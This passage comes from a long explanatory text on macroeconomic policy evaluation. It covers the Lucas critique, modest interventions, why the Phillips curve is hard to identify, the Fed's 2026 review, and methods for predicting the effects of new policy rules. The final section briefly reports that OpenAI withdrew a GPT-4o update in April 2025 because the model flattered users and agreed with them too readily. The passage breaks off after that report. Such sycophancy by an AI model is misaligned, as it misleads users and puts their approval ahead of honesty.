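A policy becomes a regime only once people expect its rule to continue, so the new regime arguably began some time after the new policy. Estimates of an equation from before and after October 1979 would then mix old and new beliefs in both periods, making a real break look smaller and more gradual than it was.

### Modest and immodest interventions

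Eric Leeper and Tao Zha made Sims's distinction quantitative in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003). A central bank can calculate the policy shocks needed to hold interest rates higher than usual for a year, then use an ordinary model to predict their effects. The prediction is reliable only if people regard those shocks as normal variation within the existing rule. Leeper and Zha called an intervention modest if it would not significantly change people's beliefs about the regime.

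To check this, they compared the effect of the planned shocks with the effects that random policy shocks usually have over the same period:

η = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Each e is the policy shock planned for one quarter, measured in standard deviations of past shocks, and each w is the effect of that quarter's shock on the variable of interest at the end of the period. If policy follows its usual pattern, η lies between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time. A plan with η in that range is modest, because people have often seen policy behave like that.

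η increases with the persistence of shocks as well as their size. If all the weights are equal and every shock is the same, η is the size of one shock times the square root of the number of quarters. A single shock of 1.5 standard deviations gives an η of 1.5, which is modest. The same shock four quarters in a row gives 3, a value that random shocks would exceed in either direction only about 0.3 per cent of the time. By then people have good reason to suspect a new rule. Leeper and Zha found that many interventions the Fed routinely considers are modest but can still have economically meaningful effects.

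Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) describe the same limit in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, which asks how a central bank should choose a path for interest rates when it is unsure of its own model. In one of their two approaches, the central bank surprises the public every quarter while people continue to expect the old rule. Kitagawa and Martinalli consider this sensible only for modest interventions over short horizons, since people would eventually notice a pattern in the surprises.

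Kitagawa and Martinalli applied the method to the Fed's position at the start of 2006, choosing rates for the next eight quarters. The recommended policy was much tighter than the Fed's actual policy, both when they treated their estimates as exact and when they allowed for uncertainty, although the second path was smoother and more moderate. Both paths required large surprises in consecutive quarters, and they acknowledge that this makes it less credible to assume the public would keep being surprised. By the equal-weights calculation, even eight surprises of only one standard deviation in the same direction would give an η of 2.8. In their other approach, the central bank announces its path in advance, which requires estimates of how people respond to announcements.

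By this measure, the 1979 change was clearly immodest. After the change, the typical error in Estrella and Fuhrer's interest-rate equation was 2.4 times as large as before. Four such errors in the same direction would give an η of about 4.8, under the rough assumption that they count equally and consist entirely of policy shocks. Orphanides's comparison suggests that the errors tended to go in one direction, because the old rule would have set systematically lower rates than the new one until about 1985.

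An intervention can also be immodest before interest rates have moved much. A new chairman who announces a new objective gives people a reason to revise their beliefs immediately, but η would not capture this because it measures only the shocks. The old equations may still be useful after an immodest intervention. In Rudebusch's simulations, everyone recognises the new rule at once, yet most coefficients change little because spending depends only weakly on interest rates. Leeper and Zha's test therefore indicates when an old model is probably safe to use. When a plan fails the test, the economist still has to find out how much behaviour depends on the beliefs that have changed.

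## How successful inflation control hides the Phillips curve

The studies of 1979 looked for equations that changed when the Federal Reserve changed its policy rule. A relationship can also disappear from the data because the central bank has become better at controlling inflation, even if households and firms behave as before.

The Phillips curve may have disappeared in this way after 1990. US unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009 and fell to 3.5 per cent by late 2019, yet inflation excluding food and energy stayed between about 1 and just over 2 per cent. Many economists concluded that the curve had become much flatter, and some concluded that it no longer existed.

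### A house with a good thermostat

Imagine a house where each litre of fuel burnt per day keeps the rooms one degree warmer than the air outside. A thermostat holds the rooms at 20 degrees, so the furnace burns 10 litres on a day when it is 10 degrees outside and 20 litres on a day when it is 0 degrees.

Someone who records only fuel use and room temperature will find no correlation between them, and could conclude that the furnace does nothing. Recording the outdoor temperature as well doesn't help, because fuel use is always exactly 20 minus the outdoor temperature, so days with the same outdoor temperature always have the same fuel use. The furnace's effect shows up only if the thermostat jams, or if someone turns it up to 22 for reasons unrelated to the weather.

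In a 2003 newspaper article, after two decades of much steadier inflation, Milton Friedman compared the Fed to a thermostat. In this analogy, the central bank's interest rate is the fuel and changes in private spending are the weather. If the bank offsets every change in spending before it affects prices, economists will see interest rates move a lot and inflation hardly move at all.

### A true slope of 0.1 and a measured slope of −2.5

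McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, applied this reasoning to the Phillips curve. They wanted to explain why inflation looks like a statistical process of its own, unrelated to the output gap, and they assumed throughout that the curve holds. A simple version of their model starts from

inflation = 0.1 × output gap + cost shock

Here inflation means the distance from the central bank's target, in percentage points. A cost shock is anything that raises prices without a rise in demand, such as more expensive oil. People always expect inflation to return to the target, so their expectations do not affect what follows.

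The central bank dislikes both inflation away from its target and output away from its normal level. It chooses the output gap, through its interest rate, to make this sum as small as possible:

inflation² + 0.25 × gap²

Suppose a cost shock has raised inflation and the bank is considering a slightly deeper slump. Each extra point of slump lowers inflation by 0.1 points, which improves the first term at a rate of 2 × 0.1 × inflation. It worsens the second term at a rate of 2 × 0.25 × the size of the slump. The bank should stop where the two are equal, which gives its policy rule:

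gap = −0.4 × inflation

A cost shock of 1.04 points, for example, leads the bank to accept output 0.4 per cent below normal, and inflation ends up at 0.1 × (−0.4) + 1.04 = 1. A shock of −2.08 leads to a gap of 0.8 and inflation of −2. Every other shock also produces a point on the line

inflation = −2.5 × gap

An economist who fits a line to these data will find a perfect relationship with the wrong sign. The line seems to imply that raising output by 1 per cent would lower inflation by 2.5 points, but the increase would actually raise inflation by 0.1 points. The size of the fitted slope, 2.5, is the bank's weight on output, 0.25, divided by the true slope, 0.1. If the bank put less weight on output, say 0.05, the fitted slope would be −0.5.

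The measured slope changes with the institution's rule even if no household or firm behaves differently, as in Haavelmo's example of the banks and the interest rate. Lucas's mechanism is absent from this model, so an economist who somehow knew the true slope of 0.1 could use it to predict the effects of any other rule.

The derivation also explains why inflation seems to move independently of demand. Under the bank's rule, inflation equals the cost shock divided by 1.04. Changes in household spending don't affect it because the bank offsets them completely.

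No real central bank has that much control. Suppose that the output gap also moves by accident, because the bank misjudges spending or its rate changes take effect late, and that these accidents have nothing to do with cost shocks. They move output and inflation along the true curve, so they pull the measured slope back towards 0.1:

| Typical size of accidental gap movements, relative to cost shocks | Measured slope |
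|---|---|
| none | −2.50 |
| equal | −0.24 |
| twice as large | 0.01 |
| four times as large | 0.08 |
| no cost shocks at all | 0.10 |

If a central bank halves the size of its policy errors, from four times the size of cost shocks to twice, the measured slope of the Phillips curve falls from 0.08 to 0.01. An economist comparing the two periods would probably report that the Phillips curve had disappeared.

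### Which data can recover the slope

This argument could explain away the absence of almost any relationship, so it needs support from data in which the central bank did not offset demand. The accidental movements in the table are one source, and policy shocks are another. If an economist can identify quarters in which output was a point higher than the bank intended, inflation in those quarters should be 0.1 points higher on average.

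A good central bank makes few large mistakes, and cost shocks hide the effects of small ones. If the mistakes and cost shocks are equally large and neither persists, an economist would need about 370 quarters of data, or more than ninety years, for the expected estimate of 0.1 to be twice its standard error. Measuring the cost shocks directly, for example by adding oil prices to the equation, would help only if the gap sometimes moves for other reasons.

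The years after 2008 are more informative. The Fed's interest rate was close to zero from December 2008 to December 2015, so the Fed could not cut it further, although it tried to support spending by other means. Unemployment was far above normal for several years, yet inflation fell only slightly. The thermostat argument can't easily explain this, because the Fed had plainly failed to keep the economy stable. Either the true slope of the Phillips curve is small or something else was holding inflation up.

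Economists can estimate the Phillips curve from regional data because the Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country and so cannot offset a slump that affects only one state. Nakamura (2022) gives the example of a recession in Texas but not in Illinois. Suppose output in Texas falls 4 per cent further below normal than output in Illinois. If the true slope is 0.1, inflation in Texas should be 0.4 percentage points lower than in Illinois. A rise in world oil prices that increases costs equally in both states cancels out of the comparison, and so does the Fed's response to it.

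Economists who compare regions still have to rule out local cost shocks. A hurricane can raise both prices and unemployment in a state, which would make the curve look flatter than it is. They therefore look for slumps that began with demand, such as a national fall in orders for something that one state produces. McLeay and Tenreyro found a clear Phillips curve in data on US metropolitan areas.

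### Prices in the American states since 1978

In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022) extended the regional approach back to the Volcker disinflation. They built price indexes for US states from 1978 onwards, covering non-tradeable goods and services, such as restaurant meals, which people buy where they live. A television costs about the same in Texas and Illinois however each economy is doing, so its price barely reflects local demand.

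They were testing a widely held account of the previous forty years. According to that account, tight policy in the early 1980s caused high unemployment, which brought inflation down quickly, so the curve must have been steep. Since 1990 inflation has responded much less to unemployment, so the curve must have become flat.

Their comparison of states found that the slope was already small in the early 1980s and has declined only modestly since, which contradicts the first half of this account. They had to convert the regional slope into a national one, using a model of an economy with many regions, because a state's price index and the national index contain different goods.

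The equation behind their estimates has the same form as those in the models that most central banks use:

inflation = β × inflation expected next quarter − κ × (unemployment − natural rate) + cost shock

The number β is just below 1, and κ is the slope. Next quarter's inflation depends on what people expect for the quarter after that, and so on. Inflation today therefore depends on the unemployment people expect over many future quarters and the inflation they expect in the long run.

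Hazell and colleagues' main estimate of κ is about 0.006 for quarterly data. This is small, but the effects of unemployment add up because it falls slowly after a recession. If unemployment is one point above the natural rate and the excess shrinks by 7 per cent every quarter, the effects over all future quarters sum to about 13 times the first quarter's effect. This lowers inflation by about 0.08 points a quarter, or 0.3 points at an annual rate.

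By the same rough calculation, a recession that pushes unemployment four points above the natural rate lowers inflation by a little over one point. US consumer price inflation fell by about ten points between 1980 and 1983. Oil prices and the way the index then treated mortgage interest account for some of that fall, but a slope this small leaves most of it unexplained unless people changed their expectations of inflation.

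Long-run expectations can have this effect because they enter the equation almost one for one. If people who used to expect 8 per cent inflation indefinitely come to expect 4 per cent, inflation falls by about 4 points with no rise in unemployment. Hazell and colleagues attribute most of the sharp drop in core inflation (which excludes food and energy) in the early 1980s to such a shift in beliefs about long-run monetary policy.

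The estimates also fit the years after 1990. Economists had puzzled over "missing disinflation" after the financial crisis, when inflation fell less than their equations predicted, and "missing reinflation" later, when unemployment became very low and inflation rose less than predicted. With the small slope estimated from state data, predicted inflation is close to actual inflation in both periods. Five extra percentage points of unemployment would have lowered inflation by only about 1.5 points.

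The evidence for the small slope is stronger than the evidence for the role of expectations. Comparing states removes anything that affects the whole country equally, including a change in beliefs about the Fed, so it cannot measure the effect of that change. Hazell and colleagues had to infer that effect from national data, using the small slope to limit how much of the change in inflation could be due to unemployment.

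Bond yields fit this account of the 1980s less well. The yield on ten-year government bonds was still above 13 per cent in mid-1984, when inflation was about 4 per cent. Expected inflation could have fallen a long way and still been well above actual inflation, but investors evidently either took longer than price setters to trust the new policy or demanded much more interest in case it failed.

### Anchored expectations

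Economists call long-run expectations anchored when they stay near the central bank's target regardless of news about inflation or unemployment. Hazell and colleagues attribute most of the increase in inflation's stability since the 1990s to firmer anchoring. Firmer anchoring can also flatten the measured Phillips curve, but by a different mechanism from McLeay and Tenreyro's.

Suppose a one-point fall in unemployment raises inflation by 0.3 points if long-run expectations stay the same. If the central bank has let past booms continue, people may also take low unemployment as a sign of higher inflation to come. If they raise their long-run forecast by 0.5 points for each one-point fall, the measured effect is 0.8. Once they trust the bank to keep inflation at its target, they stop raising their forecast and the measured effect falls to 0.3.

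Firms in this example respond to unemployment in the same way in both regimes. But people now forecast differently because the policy rule has changed, which is what Lucas described. In McLeay and Tenreyro's model, by contrast, nobody outside the central bank behaves differently.

Both explanations have probably been true since 1990, but they have different implications for a central bank that sees a flat curve and is tempted to let the economy run hot. If McLeay and Tenreyro's explanation holds, the true slope has been there all along, and the bank could calculate the extra inflation in advance if it had good regional estimates. If anchored expectations flattened the curve, even a good estimate of 0.3 would be reliable only while people expected the bank to keep to its target. If the bank held unemployment low for years and ignored the resulting inflation, the effect could return to 0.8,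 and the bank could not predict this using data from the anchored years.

### Whether the curve steepened after 2020

US consumer price inflation rose from under 2 per cent at the start of 2021 to 9.1 per cent in June 2022, then fell to about 3 per cent by June 2023. Unemployment was 3.6 per cent in both of those Junes. If the Phillips curve has a slope of 0.3, unemployment that far below any plausible natural rate would add perhaps half a point to inflation.

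One explanation is that the curve is bent. In *It's Baaack* (2023), Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson measured spare capacity by the number of job vacancies per unemployed person, which reached about two in early 2022. They argued that the curve becomes steep once vacancies outnumber the unemployed, because firms then have to offer higher pay to hire one another's workers. This could also explain the painless fall in inflation, since vacancies dropped sharply in 2022 and 2023 while unemployment barely moved.

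In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard traced most of the initial surge in inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods such as cars. They found that the tight labour market mattered less at first but had more lasting effects. When these shocks to prices and supply faded, inflation could fall without a recession because long-run expectations had hardly moved. Households surveyed by the University of Michigan in 2022 expected inflation of about 3 per cent a year over the following five to ten years, not much more than before the pandemic.

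National data are a poor way to decide between these accounts, partly because of the thermostat problem. The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, so for a year it did little to offset the boom in demand. The measured curve should therefore have become steeper even if the true one had not changed.

Regional evidence avoids that problem. Andrea Cerrato and Giulia Gitti compared US metropolitan areas and estimated that the slope fell to about zero during the first year of the pandemic, then rose to more than three times its earlier value from March 2021. This is the best evidence for a real steepening, though it comes from a short and very unusual period. People were moving between cities to work from home, which changed local rents and labor supply at the same time as local demand.

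The question was still open in 2025. In *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation* (2025), Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier re-examined the case for a bent curve and found it much less secure than its supporters had suggested. In related work, they attributed recent inflation mainly to expectations and to supply shocks that affected most of the economy.

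According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), inflation had been well above 2 per cent for more than five years, partly because of energy prices. In the Fed's June 2026 projections, the median official expected it to fall from 3.6 per cent in 2026 to 2.3 per cent in 2027, with unemployment at about 4.3 per cent. With a Phillips curve slope of 0.3, lowering inflation that much would take more than four extra points of unemployment. The projection therefore requires cost shocks to fade and expectations to stay anchored, or a curve much steeper than Hazell and colleagues found. Five years of above-target inflation is also a harder test of anchoring than anything in the data from 1990 to 2020.

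### The Fed's review under Kevin Warsh

Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026 and announced a review of its methods in June. One of the review's five task forces covers "inflation frameworks". Warsh said it would examine what drives inflation, how far the Fed is responsible for it and how to measure it, but would not reconsider the 2 per cent target. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named Greg Mankiw, William White and Thomas Sargent as the task force's leaders. Sargent had written with Lucas about the failures of the 1970s.

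The slope of the Phillips curve falls within that remit, but the review has settled nothing about it. Warsh hoped that most of the task forces would finish by the end of the year. They had not yet made their recommendations in November, when the Cato Institute commented on a conference held for the task force on productivity and jobs.

In his August speech at Jackson Hole, Warsh said that inflation is not "necessarily mean-reverting", as Mint's *Warsh's Jackson Hole address outlined key principles for central banks* reports. Anyone looking only at data from 1990 to 2020 could easily believe that inflation returns to 2 per cent by itself, just as the room in the example seems to return to 20 degrees by itself. In both cases, an institution or a device keeps acting to maintain that stability.

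Warsh also thinks the Fed has spoiled one of its own measurements. In his view, market prices are probably the most important source of information for central bankers. But at the June press conference he said the Fed is "blind" to that information when markets only reflect what the Fed has said. This is one reason he opposes forward guidance, the Fed's statements about where it expects to set interest rates.

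Less guidance would probably make bond prices somewhat more informative about the economy. But they would still reflect the Fed's behaviour, because a bond's value depends on future interest rates, which the Fed largely determines. Traders would still have to guess how the Fed would respond to each piece of data, and their guesses would affect the prices that the Fed reads.

Warsh has cited the Lucas critique to defend saying less, as Mint's *The Nobel Prize message for Kevin Warsh* and a critical policy note from the Levy Institute (2026) both report. Lucas himself wanted policy makers to be open with the public. These positions are compatible if the Fed explains its policy rule clearly and declines only to forecast its next decision, but not if it leaves people to infer the rule from its decisions.

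## Predicting the effects of a policy that has not been tried

A central bank considering a new policy rule has no data from a regime in which people expected that rule. Economists have two main ways to estimate the rule's effects without such data. Lucas and Sargent proposed modelling the decisions of households and firms, then working out what they would decide under the new rule. A more recent approach starts from how the economy responded to past policy shocks and uses much less theory about why. Both produce a policy counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy rule.

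### Solving a model again under the new rule

In Lucas and Sargent's programme, the economist estimates a model's deep parameters from data generated under the old rule, then solves the model again with the new rule in place. Beraja (2022), in *A Semi-structural Methodology for Policy Counterfactuals*, gives a small example of the kind of model that central banks use. Leaving out the shocks, it has three equations:

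output = expected output − 0.5 × (interest rate − expected inflation)

inflation = 0.9 × expected inflation + 0.3 × output

interest rate = 0.7 × expected inflation + 0.5 × output + 0.6 × last quarter's rate

Every variable is measured as a distance from its normal level, and "expected" refers to the next quarter. The first equation describes households that postpone spending when the real interest rate is high. The second is a Phillips curve for firms that can change their prices only occasionally, and so look ahead when they do. The third is the policy rule. The programme treats the numbers in the first two equations as staying the same when the rule changes.

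Suppose last quarter's interest rate was one point above normal. The economist looks for values of output, inflation and the interest rate that satisfy all three equations when people forecast correctly. Under this rule, the rate is still 0.38 points above normal this quarter, and output is 0.35 per cent below normal. Next quarter, each of these gaps will be 0.38 times its current size, so people expect output to be 0.13 per cent below normal and inflation 0.06 points below. Putting these forecasts into the first equation gives −0.13 − 0.5 × (0.38 + 0.06) = −0.35, which matches this quarter's output.

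Now suppose the central bank stops responding to output, so the 0.5 in its rule becomes zero. The economist leaves the other two equations alone and solves again:

| Effect this quarter of a rate one point higher last quarter | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Inflation | −0.16 | −0.34 |
| Output | −0.35 | −0.63 |

Output falls nearly twice as far, because households know that the bank will no longer cut its rate when output is weak. An economist using the old figure of −0.35 would have predicted little more than half of the fall.

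The models that central banks use add investment, wages, habits in spending and many other details. A standard example, which Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007, has seven kinds of shock, but economists solve it in the same way.

### Whether deep parameters are deep

The second solution is only right if firms' pricing equation really stays the same. In most of these models, its slope depends on how often firms change their prices. The economist assumes that a fixed share c of firms keep their old price in any quarter, which makes the slope proportional to

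(1 − c) × (1 − βc) / c

where β is a discount factor just below 1. If c is 0.75, a firm changes its price once a year on average. If c is 0.5, it does so every six months and the slope is about six times as large.

Firms may change prices more often when inflation is high, so c may depend on the policy rule. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez looked for such changes in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007) by estimating a model of the US economy in which parameters could drift over time and households and firms knew about the drift. The Federal Reserve's response to inflation changed over the sample. The parameters for price and wage setting also changed, and prices appeared more flexible when inflation was high.

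That is to be expected if firms choose when to change their prices. It is weaker evidence about any particular change of policy, because an estimated parameter can also drift when the model omits some other variable. A central bank can probably treat c as fixed if it wants to respond a little more to output, but it can't if it wants to compare 2 per cent inflation with 10 per cent.

A parameter can also change when nobody's tastes do, because the model replaces millions of households with one. Suppose 600 people out of 1,000 have jobs, and a 1 per cent pay rise would persuade six more to work, increasing employment by 1 per cent. The government then increases benefits, so that only 500 people work, but ten others are close enough to taking a job that the same pay rise would persuade them. It would now increase employment by 2 per cent. An economist who modelled these people as a single average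 household would conclude that the household's willingness to work for higher pay had doubled.

Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide tested for this problem in a 2013 paper. They simulated an economy of households that differ in wealth and productivity under several tax and benefit policies, then fitted a model with one household to the artificial data. The estimated parameters for tastes and technology shifted with fiscal policy, although the true ones were constant. The resulting errors in predicting the effects of policy were large compared with the uncertainty that an economist using the model would have reported. The simulation doesn't establish how large the errors are in real data, but it shows that an economist can derive every equation from optimising behaviour and still end up with parameters that depend on policy.

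V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan made a broader attack in *New Keynesian Models: Not Yet Useful for Policy Analysis* (2009). Their main target was Smets and Wouters' model. One of its shocks pushes wages up, but the model doesn't specify why. Unions may have gained bargaining power, or workers may have come to value their free time more. Employment falls in either case, but the central bank may want to resist the fall if unions caused it, and should let it happen if people want to work less. Chari and colleagues also objected that firms in the model automatically raise their prices with past inflation, so every price changes every quarter, while many actual prices stay the same for months.

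In 2012, Smets, Wouters and Jordi Galí answered the point about wages by adding data on unemployment, which helps to separate two explanations for a rise in wages. If unions push wages up, unemployment rises because more people want jobs than can find them, whereas people who want to work less leave the labour force and are not counted as unemployed. The method depends on the model correctly measuring how much people want to work.

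Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) argue in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* that the cause of a shock often doesn't matter for predicting a policy's effects. To predict how much a given rise in demand will increase a price, an economist needs to know the slope of supply but not why demand shifted in the past. Similarly, for a broad class of linear models, one that forecasts accurately under the old rule and gets the effects of interest rates right will correctly predict inflation and output under a new rule, even if it mislabels the shocks. Chari and colleagues' objection therefore has much less force against predictions of what a rule would do than against advice on which rule is best, because a central bank still has to know whether a fall in employment is a problem before it can decide how strongly to respond.

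However, economists usually estimate all parts of such a model together, so a mistake about the shocks can distort the estimated effects of policy, as Caravello and colleagues acknowledge.

Modellers can be another source of bias. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* (2021) extends Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon's objection to Lucas's remedy by assuming that people also anticipate economists' advice. If people have already planned for a new policy because they expected modellers to recommend it, estimates of its effect can be too high, too low or wrong in sign. The paper's worked example is the US tax cut of 2017.

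### Models that fit the same data

A perfect fit to past data does not show which model to use. Beraja compares the small model above with one in which firms borrow to pay for materials and labour, so a higher interest rate raises their costs. With suitable parameter values, both models produce the same data under the old rule but predict different responses to shocks under the new one. The differences in his example are less than 10 per cent, but no amount of data from the old rule could show which prediction is right.

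Other differences between models do not matter, because any two models with the same equations predict the same effects of a new rule, even if they explain behaviour differently. For example, if firms pay too little attention to the future, their pricing equation can have the same numbers as before, 0.9 and 0.3, but for a different reason.

Beraja uses this to avoid choosing a complete model. Each equation for private behaviour could contain expected, current and past values of output, inflation and the interest rate, and three shocks, which makes 12 coefficients. Data from the old regime and knowledge of the old rule provide six conditions on them. The economist has to assume another six, for example that the interest rate does not enter firms' pricing directly. The economist can then calculate all 12 coefficients and solve the equations under the new rule.

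The economist no longer has to explain why firms behave as they do, but still has to know which variables affect them. In the example, the assumption that interest rates do not affect pricing is false in the model where firms borrow. Beraja suggests choosing restrictions that many models share, or trying several restrictions and seeing how much the answer changes. Agreement among models is useful evidence only if they do not all contain the same mistake.

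### Building a new rule from past shocks

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) replace most of these restrictions with evidence on policy shocks. They combine shocks to the old rule so that interest rates follow the path that the new rule would produce.

Suppose a cost shock raises inflation by 1.0 percentage points this year and 0.8 next year under the old rule. The central bank wants to know what would happen under a rule that keeps inflation at its target in both years. Economists have measured the effects of an immediate tightening (shock A) and of a tightening that the bank announces now and carries out next year (shock B). People respond to the announcement, so shock B lowers inflation this year as well.

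To keep inflation at target next year, the bank needs 0.8 of shock B, because A has no effect on inflation that year. This also lowers inflation by 0.4 points this year. The remaining 0.6 points require 0.6 of shock A. The same weights give the cost in output, using illustrative figures for the effects of each shock:

| Effect | Cost shock | Shock A | Shock B | Cost shock + 0.6 A + 0.8 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
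| Inflation this year | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Inflation next year | 0.8 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Output this year | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Output next year | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

The new rule would therefore lower output by 1.2 per cent this year and 1.3 per cent next year, compared with 0.2 per cent in each year under the old rule. The economist needed no equation for households or firms. The calculation works because people in the example learn the whole plan at the start, so they expect the same interest rates as under the new rule and make the same decisions.

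An older method, which Sims and Zha proposed in 1995, needs only one kind of shock. The bank would use a full shock A this year and surprise people with another 0.8 of A next year. Inflation is again zero in both years, but output falls by 1.2 per cent and then by 1.5 per cent. This answer is wrong for a rule that people understand, because it assumes that firms do not expect next year's tightening. The tightening therefore does nothing to hold down prices this year, and the bank has to tighten more immediately. This error is a small example of the Lucas critique, and it is harmless only when the surprises are modest in Leeper and Zha's sense.

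The method also works for rules that respond to the economy. For a rule that sets the interest rate at 1.5 times inflation, the economist chooses the weights so that this relationship holds in every period, including those that people are still forecasting. McKay and Wolf confirmed this on an artificial economy with many different households. Repeated surprises of one kind gave the wrong path for inflation and output, two kinds came closer, and a full set of shocks announced at the start gave exactly the right path.

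The economist does not need to know the old rule. In a supplement to *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), McKay and Wolf show that the rule can have changed during the sample, provided that the private sector's equations did not. A change like the Federal Reserve's in 1979 therefore does not by itself prevent the method from working. But the method assumes the stability that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez questioned. If a new rule leads firms to change prices more often, the measured effects of A and B will change too, and the weights will be wrong.

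### When only the path of the interest rate matters

The central assumption is that a policy rule affects people only through the current and expected path of the policy instrument. For example, a household that expects a high interest rate next year will make the same choice about buying a car whether the rate comes from the central bank's usual rule or from a one-off decision.

Most models that central banks use satisfy this assumption, including some in which people are far from rational. In those models, households may hear news late or give too little weight to the distant future. The method still works if this behavior stays the same under the new rule, because the measured effects of past shocks already include it.

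Lucas's own incomplete-information model, in which each supplier sees only its own price, does not satisfy the assumption. McKay and Wolf exclude it explicitly. Their supplement lets the authorities adjust the growth of total spending in response to output, and derives how strongly suppliers respond to unexpected inflation. If local demand shocks and policy shocks are equally large, with a variance of 1, their equations give these results:

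| Extra spending growth when output is 1 per cent higher | Rise in output from 1 per cent of unexpected inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.50 per cent |
| none | 0.75 per cent |
| −1 per cent | 0.88 per cent |

When the authorities tighten policy when output is high and loosen it when output is low, the general price level becomes more predictable, so suppliers respond more strongly to a surprise in their own price. An economist who measured the effect of policy shocks under the middle rule would get 0.75 and wrongly apply it to the other rules. The rule affects both what people can infer from prices and what policy they expect.

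Lucas's tax credit example fits the assumption, because a firm's cost of using a machine depended only on this year's credit and the credit it expected next year. His example of households facing random income supplements does not fit, because the policy changed how much they could learn from a rise in income. The method therefore accounts for one of Lucas's mechanisms, changes in the expected path of policy, but not for changes in how people interpret what they see.

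*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes McKay and Wolf's result as "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". That seems right, although many of the models that economists built in response to Lucas satisfy that condition.

It also covers only rules that people understand and believe immediately, which was not the case in 1979. A public that has to work out the new rule from the bank's decisions faces the same kind of problem as Lucas's suppliers.

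McKay and Wolf also assume that effects are proportional, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect. This assumption is reasonable for comparing two ways of steadying the economy around the same inflation target, but they warn against using the method to predict the effects of changing the target. If a policy rule is weak enough to allow self-fulfilling inflation, the method finds one possible outcome but doesn't rule out the others.

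### How many shocks economists can identify

The example needed two shocks because it covered two years. A rule for the next ten years of quarterly interest rates would in principle need 40 shocks, each with a different path, but economists have only a handful. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the weights that bring the economy as close as possible to the new rule. With only shock A in the example, the best they could do is keep inflation at target this year and miss by 0.8 points next year.

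In their main application, McKay and Wolf asked how the economy would have responded to a shock to investment technology under different policy rules. They used two well-known series of US policy shocks. Romer and Romer's series, from 2004, contains the changes in the interest rate that the Fed's own forecasts do not explain, and its effect on the rate is short-lived. Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi's series, from 2015, uses movements in financial markets around Fed announcements and leads to a more gradual change in the rate. By combining the two, McKay and Wolf could come close to a standard rule for inflation and output, and to a target for total spending in current prices. They could not do the same for a rule that holds the interest rate constant, because the rate still fell considerably in the best available combination.

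The investment shock fades fairly quickly, which helped. A longer-lasting shock calls for a longer-lasting change in interest rates, and Caravello and colleagues find very little historical evidence on such changes. Nearly all the interest-rate shocks that economists have identified move rates only briefly. Even Eric Swanson's 2024 series, built to isolate news about future rates, leads to changes that are only somewhat more persistent than those from his series for the current rate.

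Caravello and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches, taking the effects of short-lived rate changes from data and using structural models only to extend them to later changes. Their four models have either one kind of household or many, and firms and unions that either look ahead rationally or discount the future too heavily. All four match the measured effects of short-lived changes about equally well.

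For some questions the choice of model hardly mattered. One was how the US economy would have behaved between 1960 and 2019 if the Fed had given equal weight to steady inflation, steady output and smooth interest rates:

| Volatility | Inflation | Output | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.98 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| New rule, using measured shocks only | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.84 |
| New rule, extended with the four models | 1.63–1.68 | 1.54–1.80 | 3.50–3.75 |

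Measured shocks alone account for most of the improvement in output. The same was true of the recession after 2008. This rule would have taken the Fed's interest rate to around −5 per cent if the Fed could have cut it without limit. The estimates again differed little between models.

The inflation of 2021 was different because forecasts at the time implied that it would last. In the models with rational firms, the recommended interest rates from the second quarter of that year were lower than forecast, because the Fed could promise high real rates years later and firms would hold down their prices at once. In the models with less forward-looking firms, the recommended rates were somewhat higher than forecast. The estimate from the measured shocks alone fell between these two results but was too imprecise to decide between them.

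So the advice depended on how much weight firms give to the distant future. In the behavioural models, that weight shrinks by 35 per cent for every quarter ahead, so an event four years away gets about a thousandth of its full weight. Caravello and colleagues took this rate from earlier work because short-lived shocks contain almost no information about it. Since the data cannot distinguish the rate from the value it would have if firms were rational, an economist can hardly be confident that it is a deep parameter.

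Modelling one household or many made little difference even here. This is somewhat reassuring about aggregation, but only for monetary policy and national totals. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide had changed taxes and benefits, which directly affect who works.

Economists also have to allow for errors in the effects they measure. Kitagawa and Martinalli used three identified shocks for the version of their 2006 exercise in which the Fed announces its path in advance. When they treated their estimates as exact, the recommended path had a different shape and sign from the one for a policy of repeated surprises. When they allowed for uncertainty, they got a moderate tightening followed by some easing. In simulations of the announced policy, the typical avoidable loss was about three times as large when they treated the estimates as exact as when they allowed for uncertainty. With three shocks for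 eight quarters, the Fed could choose only some features of the path people expected, however precisely economists had measured each shock.

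## ChatGPT's withdrawn update of April 2025 and the use of user ratings

An AI developer can test a new version of a model on a small share of its users and see how they rate it, whereas a central bank can't try out a new policy rule on a few thousand households. OpenAI ran such a test in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The users liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with them far too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

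### How developers train a model on ratings

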